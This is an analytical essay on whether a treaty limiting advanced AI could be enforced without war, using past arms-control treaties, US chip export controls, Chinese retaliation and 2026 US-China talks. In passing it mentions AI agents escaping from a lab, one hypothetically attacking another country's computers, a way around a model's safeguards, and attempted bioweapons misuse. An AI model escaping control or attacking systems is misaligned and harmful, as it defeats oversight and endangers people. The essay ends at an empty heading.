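The Washington Naval Treaty was a bargain among rivals. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but Congress didn't want to pay for it. Japan was spending almost a third of its national budget on its navy, and its chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, thought it would lose an unlimited race. The treaty stopped most battleship construction for ten years, and the United States promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam. States didn't need inspectors because a battleship took years to build and was nearly impossible to hide. They did cheat a little on cruisers. In 1936, an Italian cruiser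 docked at Gibraltar for repairs and the British discovered that it was well over the limit, but the discovery had few consequences.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended because Japan no longer wanted it. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and many Japanese officers considered this ratio an insult. After a second treaty extended the limits in 1930, a nationalist shot the Japanese prime minister who had accepted it. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and nobody threatened to attack it for leaving. It then secretly built the largest battleships in the world.

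The naval race that followed the end of the treaty limits helped to cause war between Japan and the United States. In 1940, Congress ordered an enormous expansion of the US Navy. Japanese planners expected their fleet to be about 70% as strong as the American one in late 1941 but only about 30% as strong by 1944. The American oil embargo gave Japan a more urgent reason to fight, but in Fearon's model, this kind of rapid decline also makes a state attack early. The limits had probably kept relations calmer while they lasted, but ending them led to the shift in power that they had prevented.

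### Cheating among nuclear powers

In 1983, an American satellite photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, early-warning radars had to stand on a country's border and face outward, so that they couldn't guide a nationwide missile defence. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty in January 1984. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking satellites, and American officials refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range missiles until the matter was settled. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and his government took it down.

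The United States could be patient because one radar was years from giving the Soviet Union any useful defence, and thousands of American warheads could still have reached Soviet territory. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the Reagan administration, thought verification was good enough if it caught any militarily significant violation in time for an effective response. By that standard, an AI limit could withstand a good deal of cheating if the breakout time were two years, but not if it were three weeks.

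The United States showed similar patience over the INF Treaty, but the treaty still collapsed. Under its terms, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from each country watched. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States put sanctions on two Russian firms in 2017, then left the treaty in 2019.

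The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A party could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing in 1972, the Soviet government greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked about it the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Several respected American scientists found this explanation plausible.

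Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev privately, because they didn't want to weaken him. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who defected that year, said he and his colleagues had believed that the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

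The Soviet Union hid an illegal programme for more than fifteen years, even though its staff was several times larger than the research teams of all the leading AI companies combined. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to find a small, hidden AI project. But because the other parties at first didn't know about the programme and later responded with restraint, the largest known violation of an arms-control treaty never led to a military crisis.

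The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a mixed record. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since the United States also protected allies that might otherwise have built bombs. In the 1970s, the United States made Taiwan and South Korea drop their weapons programmes by threatening to withdraw nuclear cooperation or military support.

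### What happens when nobody uses force

Countries have sometimes used force against cheaters, but the targets in these cases were defeated or weak: Germany in 1920, and later Iraq, Syria and Iran. Syria was also attacked over chemical weapons. In 2013, after a nerve-gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, the United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's main ally, helped arrange a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals. Syria kept some chemical weapons and used them. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase in 2017 and, with Britain and France, other sites in 2018. Russian troops were in the country, so American officers used an existing telephone line to help avoid hitting them, and no wider war followed.

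So the threat partly worked when the target was weak and its powerful ally wanted a settlement. When nuclear-armed states cheated, other governments protested, imposed sanctions, withheld cooperation or left the treaty. The earlier illustration assumed a 90% chance that a coalition carries out a clear threat, and nothing in the history of treaties between nuclear powers supports a figure that high. If the chance were 5%, with the chance of defiance still 10% and the chance of escalation 20%, the risk of war would be only 0.1%, but a violator would escape attack 95% of the time.

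This history weakens both sides of the argument about AI. People who fear that an AI treaty would lead to a great-power war may overestimate how willing governments are to enforce treaties. But supporters such as Yudkowsky, who want a ban enforced even at the risk of nuclear war, are asking governments to do something that none has ever done to a nuclear-armed rival. If leaders signed such a treaty while privately expecting to act as their predecessors had, the threat would be mostly a bluff. A rival that knew this history might break the treaty, expecting no attack, and discover too late that the other side was frightened enough to launch one.

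When a state catches a rival cheating on missiles, it can leave the treaty and build more missiles itself. This restores the balance without an attack, and it has kept most treaty violations from becoming wars. The same response might not work for AI. A government that feared a rival's military lead could restart its own training runs. But this would be useless to the governments that took the treaty's purpose most seriously. If they thought that ASI would kill everyone regardless of who built it, joining the race would only add to the danger.

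It is hard to tell how much the treaties themselves reduced the risk of war, because states usually sign them when relations are already improving. The United States and the Soviet Union had also avoided war for decades before their first missile limits in 1972. The INF Treaty probably helped, because it removed American missiles in West Germany that Soviet leaders feared could hit their command posts within minutes. Limits that both sides wanted seem most likely to have reduced the risk modestly, but the evidence is worse for limits that one side imposed.

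### Whether rivals must be nearly equal

States rarely sign arms-control treaties. One reason, according to Coe and Vaynman, is that the monitoring needed to prove compliance can help a rival attack. Mahmood (2026) gives another reason in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in Pakistan's Express Tribune. He argues that past treaties on strategic arms succeeded between near equals, or after one state decided it couldn't win the race and accepted a disadvantage. He finds no case in which two unequal states agreed to regulate a strategically critical technology and either the leader gave up its overall advantage or the weaker state accepted limits on developing it.

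The main American-Soviet treaties fit this fairly well, and so do the current difficulties over nuclear weapons. New START expired in February 2026, and President Trump wants a replacement that includes China. But according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has just over 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, so it has less reason to accept limits.

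But Mahmood's rule is too strict. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States gave up a fleet that it could have afforded and Britain could not have matched. Japan's acceptance of a lower ratio fits his exception for states that expect to lose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal by design, yet West Germany, Japan and Sweden all joined it although they could have built nuclear weapons. It shows that capable states sometimes accept a permanent disadvantage in return for protection or technology, although it isn't a bargain between two rivals.

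The United States is far ahead of China in AI by some measures. Mahmood puts China's domestic production of AI compute at about 4% of America's, and cites estimates that American labs are six to twelve months ahead. Some in Washington want to extend that lead to as much as two years before negotiating, so that China will settle early for fear of a worse deal later. This might work if China trusted the United States to keep the deal. But a rival that is quickly falling behind also has the most reason to attack early. In 1946, Soviet leaders responded to a much greater American lead by building their own bomb as fast as they could.

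Whether a limit preserves the American lead over China in AI matters more than the lead itself. A low cap that applied equally to both countries would give China much more reason to sign than a freeze that kept it in second place, but it would also give American critics much more reason to object.

### The argument that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, are among those critics. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect China to sign an AI treaty only to gain from it. American courts and institutions would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that its own labs did not. China is also behind in frontier models and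 the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone else would help it catch up. They compare the cheating they expect from China to Germany's under Versailles and the Soviet Union's during the Cold War, and put the chance that a treaty would really limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

Dodge and Hochberg make a good case that an authoritarian state could hide violations more easily than a democracy. An American company that trained an illegal model would have to fear leaks, journalists, lawsuits and a change of government, while the Biopreparat case suggests that an authoritarian state can keep thousands of people quiet for years. They also warn that a state that obeys a treaty learns less about the forbidden technology than one that breaks it. This would be a handicap with AI, since the violator might understand the dangerous systems much better than anyone trying to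 stop it.

But their history is one-sided. They write that Germany faced no consequences that would have deterred it from violating the Treaty of Versailles, and that the Allies lacked the will to enforce it. This is right about the 1930s but leaves out the occupations of the early 1920s, which showed that enforcement also did serious harm. They treat Soviet arms control as a failure without mentioning the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed, or the radar it eventually dismantled. Soviet governments cheated most where nobody could check and much less where inspectors counted missiles, which supports inspections at least as much as it counts against treaties.

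Dodge and Hochberg reply that AI can't be counted. The same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and they say that neither computing hours, nor models, nor engineers are "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Yet they want to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and remote access to computing, which depends on knowing where the chips go. If the United States can track chips well enough to keep them from China, states could use much of the same information to enforce a cap. Dodge and Hochberg concede that smugglers and cloud services already get around the existing controls. Such evasion would weaken a treaty, but it also weakens the controls they favor, and under a treaty China would at least have agreed to inspections.

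The United States and China distrust each other. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. It withdrew openly both times, but China could reasonably fear that a future president would abandon an AI treaty once American labs had found a way to pull ahead.

If Dodge and Hochberg are right that China would cheat, a treaty enforced by military strikes would be very dangerous, because a crisis would be nearly certain. A treaty whose worst penalty was the end of the agreement would carry much less risk of war. The United States might lose some ground before it noticed the cheating, and a short breakout time could make that loss permanent. Dodge and Hochberg advise denying China the technology and moving as fast as possible, which avoids a crisis over treaty compliance but leaves the rivalry unrestrained. They accept that states value some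 interests enough to go to war over them.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Specialists in a Stanford forum, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

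In September, the heads of several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for slower development of frontier AI. Mahmood attributes the call to the escape of OpenAI's agents, attempts to use Anthropic's Claude for bioweapons research, and growing public anxiety. A White House accord followed on 29 September. It proposes internal safety controls, an oversight team and outside audits, but Mahmood notes that it does not legally require the signatories to act. Even a binding accord would have left Chinese labs free to continue.

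Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the only written agreement on AI between China and the United States this year. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House published matching terms, except that it called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government's text includes caps, inspections or penalties.

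Accounts of Xi and Trump's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differ. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but the article records no agreement on AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails but gave no terms, and Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

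The most specific claim came the next day from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. In November 2024, by contrast, the American and Chinese governments both said in writing that President Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but so far he is the only source for it.

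Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three issued a joint declaration. It promised dialogue on nuclear risks without a timetable, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). If the three powers won't yet accept binding terms on nuclear weapons, which they have decades of experience in counting, they are unlikely to accept armed enforcement of an AI limit soon. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. AI chips and export controls remain among their main disputes (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

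The incident channel could still reduce the risk of war. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their missiles, and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to avoid misreading each other's fleets. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese lab and attacked American computers, a quick explanation might stop the United States from treating it as a deliberate attack. But the channel would fail if either side refused to talk, as China did in February 2023, when it declined a call from the US defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country.

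## How states have reacted to restrictions on chips and AI research

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022. China's responses are the only direct evidence of how a powerful country reacts when a rival tries to slow its AI. They became faster and more damaging over time, but all were economic or legal. Neither side's steps led to military action.

### American controls and Chinese responses

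On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips, including NVIDIA's A100 and H100, and the equipment for making such chips. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) traces later US steps. *Security Holism* (Combs, 2025), testimony to a US congressional commission, pairs many of these steps with China's controls on minerals.

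| Date | American or allied step | What China did | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Complained to the World Trade Organization in December | Direct |
| March to June 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking equipment | Required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips | Retaliation |
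| October 2023 | Extended the controls to chips NVIDIA had redesigned for China | Required licences to export graphite three days later | Probably retaliation, but the EU had also begun investigating Chinese electric cars |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more equipment; blacklisted 140 entities | Banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States; investigated NVIDIA | Retaliation |
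| April and May 2025 | Required licences for NVIDIA's H20 chip and for chip-design software; warned against using Huawei's AI chips | Restricted seven rare earths, then stopped rare-earth exports | Partly retaliation for tariffs |
| July and August 2025 | Allowed sales of the software and the H20 again | Resumed licensing rare-earth magnets; told firms to avoid the H20 | Partly a bargain |
| September and October 2025 | Blacklisted 23 more entities, then the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed firms | Announced much wider controls on rare earths | Retaliation, which both sides suspended after a truce |
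| Early 2026 | Allowed sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, for a quarter of the proceeds | Kept building its own chips | No retaliation |

China took nine months to answer the first American controls with its own restrictions, but only a day to answer those of December 2024. Combs explains that it first had to write the rules and prepare its customs officers. Trivium China's *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs* adds that rare earth exporters had to report every shipment from November 2023, which gave officials a list of what they could later cut off. Combs works for Trivium China, so these views aren't independent, but Luck and Gray, in *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, also find that China's export controls developed largely in direct response to American ones. They warn that China might eventually use its controls without being provoked.

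A coalition that used export controls to enforce an AI limit against China should expect retaliation within days, which would leave diplomats little time to negotiate before the next step.

Some of China's measures would probably have come even without chip controls. China banned exports of rare-earth processing equipment in December 2023 to protect its own industry, and Combs says a January 2025 proposal to restrict battery technology had the same purpose. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) traces the disputes of early 2025 to President Trump's tariffs, which also provoked China's restrictions on seven rare earths that April.

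### How much the retaliation hurt

China's ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States changed little at first. According to Fortune (2024), Chinese customs data showed no exports of either metal to the United States that year, even before the ban. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete halt to Chinese exports of both would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01% of its annual output. In November 2025, China suspended the ban for just over a year, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*.

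Rare earths gave China much more power, because carmakers and weapons manufacturers need them for magnets and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that China stopped exporting them entirely in mid-May 2025, after the Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's AI chips. The halt affected every country, including several that had taken no action against China. In July, the United States dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American companies.

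China widened its rare-earth controls that October. The new rules required case-by-case review of exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, and Geopolitechs notes that such thresholds nearly matched those in the American controls. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but he and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea three weeks later. China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries.

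The most damaging retaliation led to negotiations. Each government could badly hurt the other's industry, and each had something it could concede. This suggests that economic pressure over AI need not turn into war, but it also raises doubts about whether the pressure would work. The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials used to refuse to bargain over security controls. If a coalition dropped its penalties for breaking an AI limit whenever the target cut off magnet supplies, the limit would soon have little effect.

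Washington's frequent reversals on chip controls could also give a rival reason to doubt that the United States would keep up sanctions for the decades an AI limit could need. In January 2025, the Biden administration proposed a licensing system for AI chips that would have covered most of the world, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. The Trump administration also required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, approved sales that summer, and in August arranged to take 15% of the proceeds. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) favours tight controls, and in September 2026 its *Sharper* (2026) still described decisions on how, or whether, to restrict China's access to advanced chips as yet to come.

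China has also acted against individual American companies. In 2022, its regulators delayed their review of Intel's plan to buy the Israeli chipmaker Tower, which effectively ended the deal. In May 2023, China told operators of important infrastructure to stop buying from the memory maker Micron. In 2020, NVIDIA had promised Chinese regulators that Chinese customers could buy a year's supply of its chips, but later American controls made this hard to do. In September 2025, the regulators declared that NVIDIA had broken the conditions they set in 2020.

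### Building chips and smuggling them

China's most important response was to make more of its own chips. It had wanted to do so for years, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading the world in every part of the industry by 2030. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher who testified to Congress in April, argues that two waves of American controls turned this ambition into an urgent national effort. The first, under Trump, cut Huawei off from TSMC, and the second came in 2022 and 2023.

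Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to Chan, and Huawei supplied about half of those. NVIDIA held at least 90% of the market before 2023. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000. Each Huawei chip is much weaker than NVIDIA's best, so Huawei connects hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity.

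China's weakness is in manufacturing. Its factories can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so they use older ones that waste more chips and raise costs. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. China could still buy a lot of other equipment under the controls. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021 and were still $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

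In his essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Amir argues that the controls moved capability instead of stopping it. Within a year of the October 2022 controls, he writes, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. This slightly overstates his case, because SMIC had already made a simple 7-nanometre chip before the controls. Chan's view seems more accurate. He thinks the controls have slowed China's AI in the short term by making large amounts of compute hard to get, but may speed up its chip industry in the long term.

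Chinese companies also evaded the controls. Huawei had its AI chips made at TSMC through other design firms, and some Chinese labs rented compute abroad. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If gathered in one place, 140,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft in about two hours. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, but inspectors would still have to find them.

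### Whether cutting off Taiwan's chips makes an attack more likely

China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. Its large military exercises around the island since 2022 followed political visits, speeches by Taiwan's leaders and American arms sales, and China did not present any of the exercises as a response to chip controls. The controls could still affect the chance of a war over Taiwan, where TSMC has its most advanced factories.

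Taiwanese politicians and many analysts have described Taiwan's chip industry as a "silicon shield" because an invasion would harm China's own economy if China depends on Taiwan's chips. The United States removed part of this shield by cutting Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and, in November 2024, ordering TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in 2025 that this is dangerous if AI matters as much as its developers think. China would then have reason to destroy TSMC's factories, since it would lose few AI chips while American companies would lose most of theirs.

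Deterring China from invading Taiwan might depend on China's access to advanced chips. In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal, that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The threat would deter China only if China expected to lose something it needed. If China already had no access to the best chips, it could ignore the threat or even welcome the factories' destruction.

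Other analysts doubt that chips matter much either way. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations (not the White House adviser of the same name) argued in 2023 that China's dependence on Taiwanese chips would not prevent a war, because its leaders would decide mainly based on politics and whether they expected to win. A war would also do far more damage to China than the loss of its chip supply. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, and China about a sixth of its annual output.

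Supporters of the controls think they make a Chinese attack less feasible. The Commerce Department justified the 2022 rules partly by citing China's military use of advanced computing. Such computing could matter more as armies use AI to find targets and direct drones. However, most missiles, ships and aircraft use older chips that China can make itself, so the controls probably do little to weaken an invasion in the near future.

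For a report published in 2023, CSIS, a Washington research institute, ran 24 war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. China failed to take the island in most of them, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. In a survey that CSIS published with a Taiwanese defence institute in 2024, only about a quarter of the American experts thought China could carry out an effective invasion, and fewer of the Taiwanese experts did. Most of the Americans thought it could impose a blockade. A blockade could stop Taiwan's chip exports to everyone and cut off its fuel, almost all of which is imported. The war games started after China had decided to invade, so they can't show whether cutting off China's chip supply would affect that decision.

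China also couldn't gain much by capturing the factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. ASML can reportedly disable its machines remotely. This doesn't weaken Thompson's argument, which is about destroying the factories rather than using them.

On balance, the controls have probably made an attack slightly more tempting, but other consequences of war still matter far more. The temptation would grow if Chinese leaders came to think that TSMC's chips were about to let the United States build ASI. A limit on AI development would reduce the temptation if it applied to both countries, but increase it if it applied only to China.

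### Copeland's theory of trade and war

The argument about Taiwan's chips is part of an older disagreement over whether trade prevents war. Liberal theorists expect it to, because fighting would interrupt trade. Realists worry that a country that depends on foreign supplies will fight to control them. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argued in a 1996 article and a 2015 book that dependence gives a state good reason to stay at peace if it expects trade to continue, but makes war more attractive if it expects others to cut it off.

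Suppose a country gains 10 if trade continues, loses 10 if its suppliers cut it off, and loses 4 if it goes to war. If it thinks the chance of a cut-off is 20%, peace is worth 6 on average. If it thinks the chance is 80%, peace is worth −6, which is worse than war. The country prefers war once it thinks the chance exceeds 70%, even if trade is still flowing normally.

Now suppose the country learns to make most of the goods itself, so that it would lose only 3 from a cut-off. Even if a cut-off were certain, it would then be better than war. By this reasoning, China's success with its own chips should make it less desperate. But a self-sufficient country would also suffer less from the sanctions that followed an attack, so its losses from war might fall below 4.

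### The oil embargo of 1941

Copeland's best-known test is Japan's decision to attack the United States. Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In 1940, Washington began restricting aviation fuel and scrap metal. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch colonial government in the East Indies did the same. Japan could no longer pay for oil from any of its main suppliers.

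Japan had a little over 40 million barrels of oil in storage. Its planners expected this to last about two years, or less if they went to war. The fields in the Dutch East Indies could replace the American oil, but Japan would have to capture them, and its leaders expected the United States to intervene. At a conference with the emperor on 6 September, Japan's leaders agreed to complete preparations for war by late October if negotiations failed. They made the final decision on 1 December and attacked Pearl Harbor six days later.

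Historians disagree about what Roosevelt intended by the 1941 oil embargo on Japan. Jonathan Utley argues that Roosevelt meant Japan to keep receiving some oil, but that officials including Dean Acheson turned the freeze on Japanese assets into a complete embargo by never releasing the money to pay for oil. Waldo Heinrichs argues that Roosevelt wanted to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union while Germany was invading it from the west. If Utley is right, the United States imposed its harshest penalty without the president fully intending it. Officials in an AI coalition could likewise turn a partial sanction into a complete one by applying it too strictly.

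Scholars also disagree about how much the oil cutoff mattered. Scott Sagan argues that Japanese leaders knew they would probably lose a long war but thought giving in would be worse. Michael Barnhart traces the conflict to the army's drive for self-sufficiency in the 1930s, which led Japan to conquer territory and made the American restrictions more likely. Eri Hotta puts more weight on politicians and officers who privately doubted that Japan could win but would not take responsibility for backing down.

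The oil embargo seems to explain when Japan attacked better than why it was in conflict with the United States. Japan had been expanding by force for a decade, and the United States demanded that it withdraw from China before trade resumed. But Japan was running out of oil, so its navy grew weaker with every month of negotiation. This fits both Copeland's and Fearon's theories well, since the shortage added to the decline that Japanese planners already expected as the American fleet grew.

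Oil embargoes do not always lead to war. In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States because it was helping Israel. American officials discussed seizing oil fields, and British intelligence took the possibility seriously, but the producers ended the embargo the following March. The United States depended much less on Arab oil than Japan had on American oil before the 1941 embargo, and it had other suppliers.

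### How chips differ from oil

Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* argues that depending on foreign AI is riskier than depending on foreign oil, because oil has many sellers while a few companies control the AI supply chain. Oil does have many sellers today, but in 1941 the United States and two friendly governments controlled nearly all the oil Japan could buy. China's position with advanced chips is fairly similar in that respect.

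In other ways, China has much less reason to panic than Japan did. Chips work for years, so existing data centres can keep running after sales stop, whereas oil has to be replaced as it is burned. China can also make its own chips, though not the best ones, while Japan could produce very little oil at home. The American controls have also always been partial. China could buy the H20 for most of 2024 and can now buy the H200. Finally, Japan hoped to capture oil fields, but China could not expect to get working chip factories by invading Taiwan.

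The comparison with Japan would become more worrying if Chinese leaders thought a decisive breakthrough was close. China's chips would still work, but they would be losing value relative to America's, as Japan's fleet was. Chan says Chinese policymakers are mainly interested in using AI throughout the economy, not in reaching AGI. If so, a chip shortage is a serious handicap but gives them no deadline for acting. That focus could change quickly, particularly after the advances of 2026.

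### When a government restricts its own developers

The United States has also restricted an American company, which angered US allies more than US rivals. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

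Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration had revealed only minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) said the department's order was novel in treating giving someone access to a model as an export.

The government relaxed the order in stages, letting selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifting the controls on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had accepted conditions, including a promise to look for security problems. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still arranging wider access to Mythos 5.

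Foreign governments reacted by talking about independence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Euronews (2026) quoted a European Commission spokesman as saying that such measures should not discriminate against partners. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that the French politician Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the EU now had to negotiate with the White House.

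The order did little immediate harm. AI Frontiers notes that customers could still use models of similar ability, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The EU had launched a programme to build more data centres and chips earlier that month, so Europe's plans for greater independence weren't simply a reaction to the order. But Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the order damaged Washington's campaign to sell American AI abroad. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Fortune (2026) that it was "a great move for China", whose companies offer models that anyone can download and keep.

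The order shows how easily a government can enforce a limit on a company subject to its laws. One letter took two of the world's most capable models offline within about a day, without inspectors or risk of war. But it also gave friendly countries a reason to build AI that Washington couldn't switch off. If they do, a later agreement will require monitoring more data centres and persuading more governments.

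China has since moved to control its own AI exports. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, says the 23 are among 40 technologies China would add to its control list, banning the export of 14 and restricting the export of 26. The bans would cover core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and from agents that serve the armed forces or important infrastructure.

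The Chinese proposal is narrower than the American order in one important way. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and the rules would not cover technology that is already public. Companies would need permission to transfer restricted technology or deploy it on computers abroad. Exporters have had to register some transfers since the day of the announcement. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October.

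China's commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). This is at least partly believable, because the list also covers medicine and solar power, and the ministry said it was worried about AI that writes and modifies malware by itself, which also worries Washington. But the proposal would give China another way to retaliate. It came three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, so a dialogue on AI has not stopped either government from treating the technology as a strategic asset.

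### How an agreed limit might be received

The chip controls were one-sided. In September 2022, weeks before they began, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies, including advanced chips. China retaliated against a policy that was meant to keep it behind and that let American labs go on as fast as they could. An agreed limit would slow both countries and give China a say in the rules. The agreement could also include a promise of a steady supply of chips to China for permitted uses, which on Copeland's theory would make war less attractive.

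Years of controls have made such a promise harder to believe. Chinese officials have seen the United States change its chip rules repeatedly and cut off allied users of an American model without warning. They would probably want to keep their own chip factories whatever a treaty offered, and the United States might see those factories as preparation for breaking the treaty.

When the United States stopped selling China its best chips, China could build its own, and no country threatened to attack its factories. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a country that hadn't joined could face a military strike if it used its own chips to train above the cap. China's main peaceful response to the chip controls would then become a reason to attack it. The calm of the past four years is therefore weak evidence that China would accept a worldwide limit it had never agreed to.

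## Sabotage and strikes without a treaty

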